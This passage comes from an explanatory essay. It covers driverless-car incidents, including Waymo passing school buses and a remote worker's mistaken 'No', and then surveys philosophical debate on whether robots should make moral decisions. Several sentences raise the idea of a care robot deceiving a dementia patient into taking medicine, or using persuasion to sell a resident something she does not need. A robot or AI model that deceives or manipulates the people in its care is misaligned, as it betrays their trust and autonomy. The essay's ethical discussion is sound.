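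The company responded by adding another rule. Between 5 and 17 November 2025, it updated every affected car so that staying still for a school bus took priority over getting out of the way. By then police had issued 12 citations, though nobody had been hurt.

Waymo cars kept passing stopped school buses after the recall. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, judged that the recall had not solved the whole problem. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of the repair because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the repair was complete. The review covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). That is encouraging,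 but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation depends on somebody recording the offence and the police acting on it.

### The wrong answer from Michigan

One of the later incidents, which had a different cause, occurred on the morning of 12 January 2026, when an empty Waymo car in Austin approached a school bus that was picking up children. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives a preliminary account of the sequence of events. The NTSB investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles.

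1. The Waymo car stopped, the first vehicle to do so. Three cars driven by people then passed the bus in another lane.
2. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistance worker: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
3. A fourth human driver passed the bus.
4. The worker, in Novi, Michigan, more than a thousand miles away, answered "No".
5. The Waymo car drove past the bus with its stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed.

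Nobody was hurt. The software had stopped and asked when in doubt, as many researchers want a robot to do. The person it asked made an error of perception and got the facts wrong. But the designers had also let a single word from a remote worker release the car. A wrong "Yes" makes the car wait a little longer than it needs to, while a wrong "No" could kill a child. A system that accounted for this difference would require stronger evidence to go than to stay.

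Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers, and Education Week (2026) mentions other videos in which people pass buses alongside automated cars. The Waymo car did no worse than the other vehicles that passed. But careless drivers act separately, whereas a company that finds a fault can correct it in every car at once, so it seems fair to expect more of the company.

Remote workers let a company put self-driving cars on the road before the software can handle every situation alone. They also make the crash record harder to interpret, because it reflects the performance of both the software and the people who assist it. School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine, reports that a Senate investigation has raised concerns about how the industry uses remote workers.

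### Fire engines and dark traffic lights

Stopping is usually a car's safest response to uncertainty, but it can sometimes be a mistake. In 2022 and 2023, San Francisco's fire department recorded dozens of cases in which driverless cars from Waymo and Cruise got in the way of emergency crews. Wired described a case from April 2022 in which a fire engine pulled into the oncoming lane to pass a parked rubbish lorry and met a Cruise car, which stopped and stayed where it was. The engine got through only after the lorry's driver ran back and moved the lorry.

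The Cruise car obeyed the rule about giving way but did not understand the rule's purpose, so it did not reverse. A person would have seen the need to reverse from what the fire crew was trying to do. Companies have responded by improving siren detection and training fire crews, and a 2024 California law lets emergency officials order driverless cars out of an area. Most of these measures rely on people outside the car to supply the judgement it lacks.

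A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed the limits of remote help. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo later said that its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for a remote worker to confirm, and there were so many at once that the answers came late. The cars already had the right rule, so this was mainly a failure of the arrangements for help. Each request was reasonable, but together they left cars blocking the road when the city most needed clear streets. Waymo's remedy was to give its cars information about power cuts so that they would cross more decisively.

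### A child near a school

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 am, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports that the car had just dropped off a passenger outside the school and turned into a side street. The girl got out of a vehicle in a queue and hurried across the road, passing between that vehicle and a large SUV. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph, braked but struck her with its front right corner. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A remote worker called the emergency services.

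The car in NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) was well within the 25 mph limit, though a 15 mph zone ended about 40 feet before the point of impact. Investigators set out to examine whether it had used "appropriate caution", given the hour, the other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. That question involves moral common sense as well as reaction time, because a careful driver who saw all this might slow down before any child appeared in the car's path. Braking distance rises with the square of speed, so a car at 12 mph needs half the distance to brake that it would at 17 mph.

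Whether the car should have slowed further is a judgement about how much delay to accept for a child who may not be there. Many human drivers would have been going faster. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its account in March 2026, so it is too early to call the collision a failure of judgement or an unavoidable accident. If investigators find fault, an engineer could add a lower speed limit around schools at certain hours, which would cover this street but not a park on the day of a children's party.

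### On the pavement and in the home

Delivery robots are light and slow, so their failures seldom injure anyone badly and more often involve manners or access. In 2019 Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user and doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh, wrote in CityLab that while she was crossing a busy road, a delivery robot blocked the dropped kerb she needed to reach the pavement. It stayed there as the lights changed, with her still in the road. The university temporarily suspended the trial.

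The robot touched nobody, so a collision sensor would have recorded nothing wrong. The robot lacked the knowledge that a dropped kerb may be a wheelchair user's only way out of the road. Engineers can mark dropped kerbs on a map as places not to wait, much as they can teach a car about school buses, but only once they know of the problem.

There is much less evidence about robots in the home. The best-known humanoid for sale to households is 1X's NEO. Stanford HAI lists its price as about $20,000, or $499 a month, with American deliveries due in 2026, and notes that humanoid makers tend to offer plans rather than verified results. In October 2025, Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal watched NEO fetch water and load a dishwasher while a person in a virtual-reality headset controlled every movement. 1X planned to use such operators for chores the robot had not yet learned. It said owners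 would have to approve each session, and could blur people in the picture and make rooms off-limits.

Remote operation gives the robot a person's common sense but lets a stranger see into the home. The owner can agree to this, while a visiting grandchild or a cleaner may not know that anybody is watching. The operator may also lack important facts. A remote worker deciding whether a bath is safe could read the thermometer through a care robot's camera, but would not know that the resident has nerve damage in her feet unless somebody had shared her medical notes, which would further reduce her privacy.

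### What incident reports leave out

The school-bus passings in Waymo's recall would not appear as failures in crash statistics, because none involved a collision. Reports of the passings give the number of failures but not the number of times a car waited properly, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. The count also depends on whether passings are recorded. Austin's buses carry cameras that film passing cars. Los Angeles, where Waymo drives about three times as many miles, had no documented cases in January 2026, according to Education Week, which could mean better driving or fewer recordings.

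Reports also rarely include the reason for a machine's behaviour. The recall report is unusual in tracing the car's behaviour to two competing rules. Without that explanation, an observer might have assumed that the car had not detected the bus. Good judgement is recorded much less often than bad judgement, because nobody files a report when a car slows down for a ball that rolls into the road.

### Caution or judgement?

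One reading of this record is that robots don't need moral reasoning to be safe. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, attributes the advantage of driverless cars to the fact that people "can be impaired or drowsy or suffer lapses in attention". A car without these weaknesses avoids many injuries even though it has no concept of why injuries are bad. In Moor's terms, it is an implicit ethical agent. Companies can also keep such a car away from situations it handles badly. NHTSA records that when Waymo found its cars might slow down and then drive into floodwater on faster roads, it tightened the weather limits and updated the maps while it worked on a full repair.

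The other reading is that attention and caution have dealt with the easier problems, and that preventing many of the remaining failures requires understanding what rules are for and what people are trying to do. The cars at the school bus and in front of the fire engine had detected those vehicles. More caution would have helped with the bus but worsened the obstruction of the fire engine.

Not every remaining failure supports this second reading. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) describes cars that drove past ramp closures, which better barrier detection might prevent. Even the school-bus law, which requires cars to stay still until the stop arm goes in, is simple enough to write down. The difficulty came from combining it with another reasonable rule, and engineers could fix that conflict once they found it.

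The record therefore supports the first reading for ordinary driving, where the law is detailed, the same situations recur and a company can correct thousands of cars overnight. The system still needs moral common sense, but engineers, regulators, remote workers and people who complain supply it. This arrangement would be harder to copy in a care home, which has no equivalent of the highway code and where each resident is different. It also relies on somebody noticing the mistake. Austin could put cameras on its buses, but few care home residents would want one in the bathroom, so a robot's makers might learn of its mistakes there only if the resident could report them.

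## Should robots make moral decisions at all?

Some philosophers object to building artificial moral agents because they want people to keep making moral judgements for robots, as they do for driverless taxis. Matthias Scheutz thinks robots will do too much harm without moral abilities of their own.

### The argument for moral competence

Scheutz argues in four steps.

1. Robots that make their own decisions will face morally charged situations, because almost any everyday choice, including the choice to do nothing, can end up harming somebody.
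2. Designers can't foresee all these situations. New people, objects and events keep turning up, and owners use robots in ways that nobody planned. If the robot learns as it works, its designers have even less control over what it does.
3. Precautions that suit the situations designers did foresee can fail in others, and may even cause harm.
4. Therefore, unless society bans autonomous robots, which Scheutz considers unrealistic, the only way to minimise harm is to build robots that can recognise morally charged situations and resolve them as people do.

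One of his examples for the third step is a warehouse robot that stops suddenly when a person comes near. A worker who was about to dash past runs into it and gets hurt. Another reason is Bertram Malle's point that people won't trust a robot with no grasp of norms.

The first three steps are hard to dispute, but they don't justify the word "only" in the fourth. The warehouse robot needed to predict better where the worker was going, which isn't a moral ability. The engineers who build a robot's moral reasoning can't foresee every situation either, so that reasoning may also fail in a new one. Experiments would have to show whether it fails less often than simpler precautions do.

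### Safe robots or moral robots?

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) asked the people who build such machines to justify the project, instead of leaving critics to explain what was wrong with it. Machine ethicists have answered this critique more fully than any other. Formosa and Ryan replied to it point by point in *Making Moral Machines*.

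Van Wynsberghe and Robbins distinguish between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role in it. Trainers make sure a therapy dog is safe around care home residents, but nobody expects the dog to reason about ethics. Corti, an AI system, estimates the risk of a heart attack from the caller's breathing and speech during an emergency call. A life may depend on the call, but the human operator makes the decision. Using robots in hospitals therefore doesn't make artificial moral agents inevitable.

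They also think that engineers already know how to prevent machines from hurting people. Lawnmowers have guards, lift doors have sensors, and people don't use chainsaws around small children. If every machine that could cause harm needed moral reasoning, and the misuse of personal data counted as harm, then every internet-connected kettle would need it.

Formosa and Ryan agree about kitchen appliances but argue that some other machines do need moral reasoning. They describe three kinds of case in which safety features are not enough:

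- Doing nothing would allow harm. A safe robot won't knock anyone into a river, but it won't pull anyone out either.
- The robot has to decide whose safety comes first, as a robotic triage nurse would if there were too little medicine for everyone.
- Safety conflicts with another value, as when a patient refuses a pill.

Even then, they would let a robot make the decision only if leaving it to a person was impossible, too slow, too inefficient or otherwise inappropriate.

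The river example is less convincing than the other two. An engineer could program a robot to pull people out of water without giving it any concept of duty. The robot would need something more if two people fell in, or if a swimmer didn't want to be rescued.

Part of this dispute is about labels. Formosa and Ryan count a driverless car as a simple artificial moral agent if it swerves towards the lane with fewer pedestrians because it calculates that this maximises happiness. Another car might swerve the same way because its engineers programmed it to minimise casualties, and an observer could not tell the two apart. Anderson, Neely and colleagues (2019), a group of machine ethicists who responded to the critique, use the term even more broadly, to include machines that designers have built to avoid unethical consequences. By that definition, the safe robots that van Wynsberghe and Robbins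 recommend are already artificial moral agents.

The label "moral" still matters because people may take it to mean that the robot cares about them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think this encourages a one-sided and deceptive relationship, which is especially dangerous for a lonely resident.

### Trust, misuse and better judgement

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also reject four other reasons for building artificial moral agents.

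| Reason for building them | Objection | Formosa and Ryan's reply |
|---|---|---|
| The public would trust robots more | It makes no sense to call a machine unpredictable and ask people to trust it | People can trust machines, but moral abilities may raise or lower that trust |
| Robots could refuse to be misused | It is often unclear what counts as misuse | A machine that can't consider the question does no better |
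| Robots could reason better than people | This assumes that moral truths exist and that we can know them, and good judgement may need emotions | In a crash, a car has time to weigh moral considerations and a driver doesn't |
| Building them would teach us about morality | Ethical theories have little to do with how people actually reason | The Andersons say their program found a principle of medical ethics that nobody had stated |

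The disagreement over misuse is the most relevant to design. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins show how hard it is to say what a good machine would do by imagining a woman who has had a few drinks and is trying to escape a violent partner, but whose car has a breathalyser lock that stops it from starting. Formosa and Ryan reply that the lock is no improvement, because it stops her from leaving whatever the circumstances. They are right that the lock still involves a moral decision, which its designers made without considering cases like hers. But a car that accepted excuses would have to tell true ones from false ones, and drunk drivers would soon learn which excuses it accepted.

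Formosa and Ryan concede that trust doesn't settle whether robots should make moral decisions. A bomb that explodes every time is easier to predict than a weapon that might not fire if it detects a child. A care robot might also have moral reasons to deceive a patient with dementia into taking her medicine, and deceiving her would make it less trustworthy.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills. Since they wrote, companies have begun to use general-purpose language models to plan robots' actions. These models can give moral verdicts whether or not anyone advertises the ability, so a moratorium might now change companies' advertising more than what their robots can do.

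### Can a machine judge without a list of principles?

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser looked for an objection that would hold however good the technology became. They were writing about autonomous weapons, but their first argument applies to any robot. The philosopher John Danaher sets it out in *Should we stop killer robots* (2015):

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that people can reduce it to an exhaustive list of principles.
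2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Therefore, machines cannot exercise moral judgement.

Several philosophers have defended the second premise. John McDowell argued that however carefully somebody drafts a moral code, there will be cases where applying it mechanically seems wrong. Jonathan Dancy holds that moral judgement always depends on the particulars of a case and never on general principles. Others accept principles but think people need judgement to apply them. Someone who knows that cruelty is wrong, for example, still has to recognise that a joke is cruel. The exceptions people make for queue-jumpers support at least McDowell's version.

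The first premise is weaker. Danaher notes that a machine can learn from sample cases without anyone writing out the principles. Formosa and Ryan make a similar point about the board game Go, which programs mastered even though experts struggle to put their own skill into rules. Language models have strengthened this reply. They run on computer code, but nobody gave them a complete list of moral principles, and they can still often discuss exceptions to a rule sensibly, if not consistently. McDowell could therefore be right about morality without this limiting what they can do.

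Purves and his co-authors could reply that such a model only imitates the results of judgement. That reply no longer depends on the claim that moral judgement cannot be codified, and it leads to their second argument.

### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argue that even if a robot's moral decisions were as good as a person's, using the robot as a weapon would still be wrong, because it can't act for the right reasons when it decides who lives and dies. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, restates this argument and rejects it as unsound.

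They compare the robot to a sociopathic soldier who obeys the laws of war but is unmoved by the moral reasons behind them. Armies sometimes recruit such people by accident, but a policy of recruiting them in large numbers would disturb most of us, even if they attacked only legitimate targets.

Danaher answers with a comparison based on invented figures. In it, a human soldier with sound moral judgement is slow and makes factual mistakes, so he selects the wrong target 20% of the time, while a machine that can't respond to moral reasons does so 5% of the time. Over 100 attacks, an army that chose the soldier would hit 15 more wrong targets. People living near the fighting would have good reason to prefer the machine. Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill*, adds that human soldiers don't necessarily act ideally either.

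Purves and his co-authors accept that a much better record by the machines could outweigh their objection, so it does not justify an absolute ban.

A care robot's reasons matter partly because they affect what it will do next. Researchers already test for such reasons in language models when they assess moral competence separately from whether the model's verdicts are correct.

A resident may also want her room warmed by someone who cares that she is cold. If the robot doesn't care about anything, improving its performance won't meet that need. She might still prefer a warm room from an indifferent robot to waiting an hour for a kind nurse, but that is for her to decide.

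### Does a moral agent have to feel?

The philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that algorithms are not moral agents because they can't feel pleasure or pain, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. When Google's image-recognition software turned out to be racist, people blamed those who had designed and introduced it, not the algorithm.

Parthemore and Whitby (2012), in *Moral Agency, Moral Responsibility, and Artefacts*, set further conditions for moral agency, which no existing robot comes close to meeting. They define a moral agent as one that we can appropriately hold responsible for its actions. It must do the right things for the right reasons, belong to a moral community, be aware of itself and be able to communicate its moral agency to others. It must also be alive, although they would accept an artificial form of life that continually produced and maintained itself.

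Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, argues that people who try to build ethics into machines have misunderstood what ethics is. Drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, he regards it as more personal than they assume. This might matter when a robot has to apologise. A nurse who apologises for burning a resident may lie awake over it and find it hard to face the family. A robot can produce the same words without going through any of this, so the family may reasonably think that nobody has apologised.

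Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders defended the opposite view in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), arguing that something can be a moral agent without having a mind. According to Formosa and Ryan, Floridi and Sanders required an artificial agent to be interactive, autonomous and adaptable, meaning roughly that it responds to its surroundings, acts without direct outside control, and changes how it behaves based on experience. Such an agent is a moral agent if its actions can do moral good or harm. Floridi and Sanders separated accountability from responsibility, so people can identify a machine as the source of a harm, and modify, disconnect or delete it, without claiming that it deserves blame.

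Their account is useful to a regulator, who has to stop harmful machines whether or not they have feelings. But its standard is so low that a program that learns to filter email could meet it, so a care home would learn nothing about the quality of a robot's judgement from knowing that it is a moral agent in this sense. Parthemore and Whitby's account better describes the kind of agent that can deserve blame, but it doesn't show that a robot without feelings would make worse decisions.

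Parthemore and Whitby also accept that people should sometimes treat a machine as if it were a moral agent. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* gives engineers a reason to prepare for this. Military robots will make mistakes, so they should be able to interpret blame and respond to it appropriately. A care robot should be able to do the same. If a resident scolds it for entering without knocking, and it knocks from then on, the scolding has worked even though the robot feels no shame.

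### Who answers for the harm?

In 2004 Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" for situations in which a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible. He was concerned with machines that learn, because their makers can't fully predict what they will do.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to war. He considered who could be held responsible if an autonomous weapon committed an atrocity. The more autonomous a weapon is, the less control its programmers have over it. The commanding officer would have to answer for actions he or she could not control. The weapon itself can't be punished. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, quotes a passage in which Sparrow accepts that an army could insist on holding the officer responsible, but thinks this would sometimes be unfair.

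His critics doubt that responsibility has to rest with one of the three. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command can solve the problem, because it already divides responsibility among many people. Formosa and Ryan compare the owner of a robot to the owner of a dog, who may be legally and even morally responsible for what the dog does despite not fully controlling it. Regulators could require manufacturers to accept liability, or make all users of driverless cars pay into an insurance scheme. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, deny that responsibility is the crucial moral question about autonomous weapons.

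These replies solve some parts of the problem better than others. Suppose a company tests a care robot thoroughly and publishes its failure rate, and the robot then scalds a resident in a way no test had revealed. The law can make the company pay, investigate and correct the fault, but it can't make anyone guilty of carelessness if nobody was careless. Families sometimes face the same situation when a properly tested drug has a rare side effect. They may still want to see an individual punished, and insurance won't satisfy that wish. Danaher calls the gap between wanting to punish someone and having nobody to blame the retribution gap.

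If the company skipped a test or ignored earlier complaints, however, the people who released the robot are to blame, even if the robot was unpredictable. Regulators can prevent much of the confusion by deciding, before a robot goes on sale, who will be responsible for it.

The responsibility gap is also more an objection to autonomy than to moral reasoning. A robot that chose its own movements but had no moral principles would leave the same gap. Moral reasoning might even narrow the gap if the robot recorded its decisions in an ethical black box, as Fisher and colleagues recommend.

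### Failure, misuse and lost skills

In *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, Stephen Cave and colleagues (2019) considered what could go wrong even if engineers built machines that could make moral decisions. The machines might fail, someone might misuse them, or people might lose some of their own moral judgement by relying on them.

Staff may supervise a robot less closely if they believe it is moral, so a failure could do more harm than the same failure in an ordinary robot. The knowledge a robot needs to protect people can also be used to hurt them, and Vanderelst and Winfield found that an ethical robot can easily be made unethical. For example, a care robot that can work out how to persuade a resident to accept a cooler bath could use the same skill to sell her something she doesn't need.

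Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also worry that people's moral judgement could weaken if robots make decisions for them. They cite Aristotle's view that people gain moral understanding through practice, and the philosopher Shannon Vallor's warning about "moral deskilling". Formosa and Ryan answer that one robot in a laboratory threatens nobody's skills, and that the danger depends on how many decisions people hand over. They think people could keep in practice through relationships, literature and games, and by making unhurried decisions themselves.

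This is reassuring about people in general but less so about care staff. A nurse learns to tell whether a resident is refusing a pill out of fear or after thinking it over. If a robot handles every refusal for years, the nurse may lose this ability, which the home will still need when the robot breaks down.

### Three ways to avoid moral machines

A company can confine a robot to settings where moral choices don't arise. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins give the example of AlphaGo, a program that could only play Go. Its designers couldn't predict its next move, but that was harmless because it couldn't do anything else. Robbins later called confining a machine in this way "envelopment". A dishwasher, for example, washes dishes inside a box, so it can't hit somebody with its arm as a humanoid robot at the sink might.

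To avoid moral decisions, driverless cars would need large zones with special road markings and no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan object that everyone outside these zones would still have to rely on human drivers, who may be more dangerous. A car could also break down inside a zone, or an animal could get in. Household robots would mainly lose versatility. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues that a machine can't be both generally intelligent and good unless it makes its own moral judgements. If so, a company that wanted to avoid such judgements would have to sell a bath lift and a dishwasher instead of a humanoid that does both jobs.

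Another possibility is to keep a person in charge, as with Corti. The abstract of *Incorporating ethics into artificial intelligence*, posted in The Living Library, argues that people can make many of the ethical choices such machines raise, as they have for millennia, and that there is little need to teach machines ethics. It also calls basing the case for moral machines on extreme scenarios a serious error. That is a fair criticism of trolley problems, but a care robot may face urgent choices on an ordinary night when the nurse is busy. Supervision slows the robot and takes up some of the staff time it was meant to save, and the supervisor can be wrong, as a remote worker was about a school bus. The robot also still has to recognise which decisions to pass on, so supervision reduces its need for moral common sense but does not remove it.

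Engineers can also build in safety without moral reasoning, using speed limits, soft padding or a thermostatic valve on the bath. These measures are the easiest to test, but they are less flexible. A care home that installs a valve to protect a resident with nerve damage is making a moral decision, because the valve also prevents her neighbour, who can feel heat normally, from having the 45 °C bath she wants.

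A home could combine all three by buying a robot that only runs baths, fitting the valve, and having a nurse approve any exception. This would be a sensible start, because the makers could find out how often the robot needed the nurse before they gave it more freedom.

### What evidence could settle

Researchers could test Scheutz's claim that moral competence reduces harm by comparing two robots with the same simulated residents. The robots would be identical except that one would have moral reasoning and the other only safety features. Researchers would count injuries and failed rescues, and how often each robot overruled a competent resident or called a nurse unnecessarily. To measure deskilling, they could test carers' judgement before a robot arrived and a year later, and compare the results with those from a home without a robot.

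Other disputes are about what morality requires or what deserves to be called moral, so no result would settle them. Danaher and Purves could agree on how many wrong targets a weapon hits and still disagree about whether its lack of moral reasons matters. Véliz and Floridi could watch the same robot for a year without learning anything that would settle whether a moral agent has to feel.

Building a capable machine could settle only part of the dispute over whether morality can be codified. A machine that handled unfamiliar cases as well as thoughtful people do would show that good moral verdicts don't require a complete list of principles. It would still be unclear whether the machine was exercising judgement or only producing the same answers as people who do.

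A care home doesn't have to resolve the philosophical disputes before it buys a robot, but they will arise among its residents. One resident may refuse to let a robot bathe her because she wants to be touched only by someone who can care about her. She hasn't made a factual mistake, and evidence that the robot is safe wouldn't address her objection, so the home should have a person bathe her instead.
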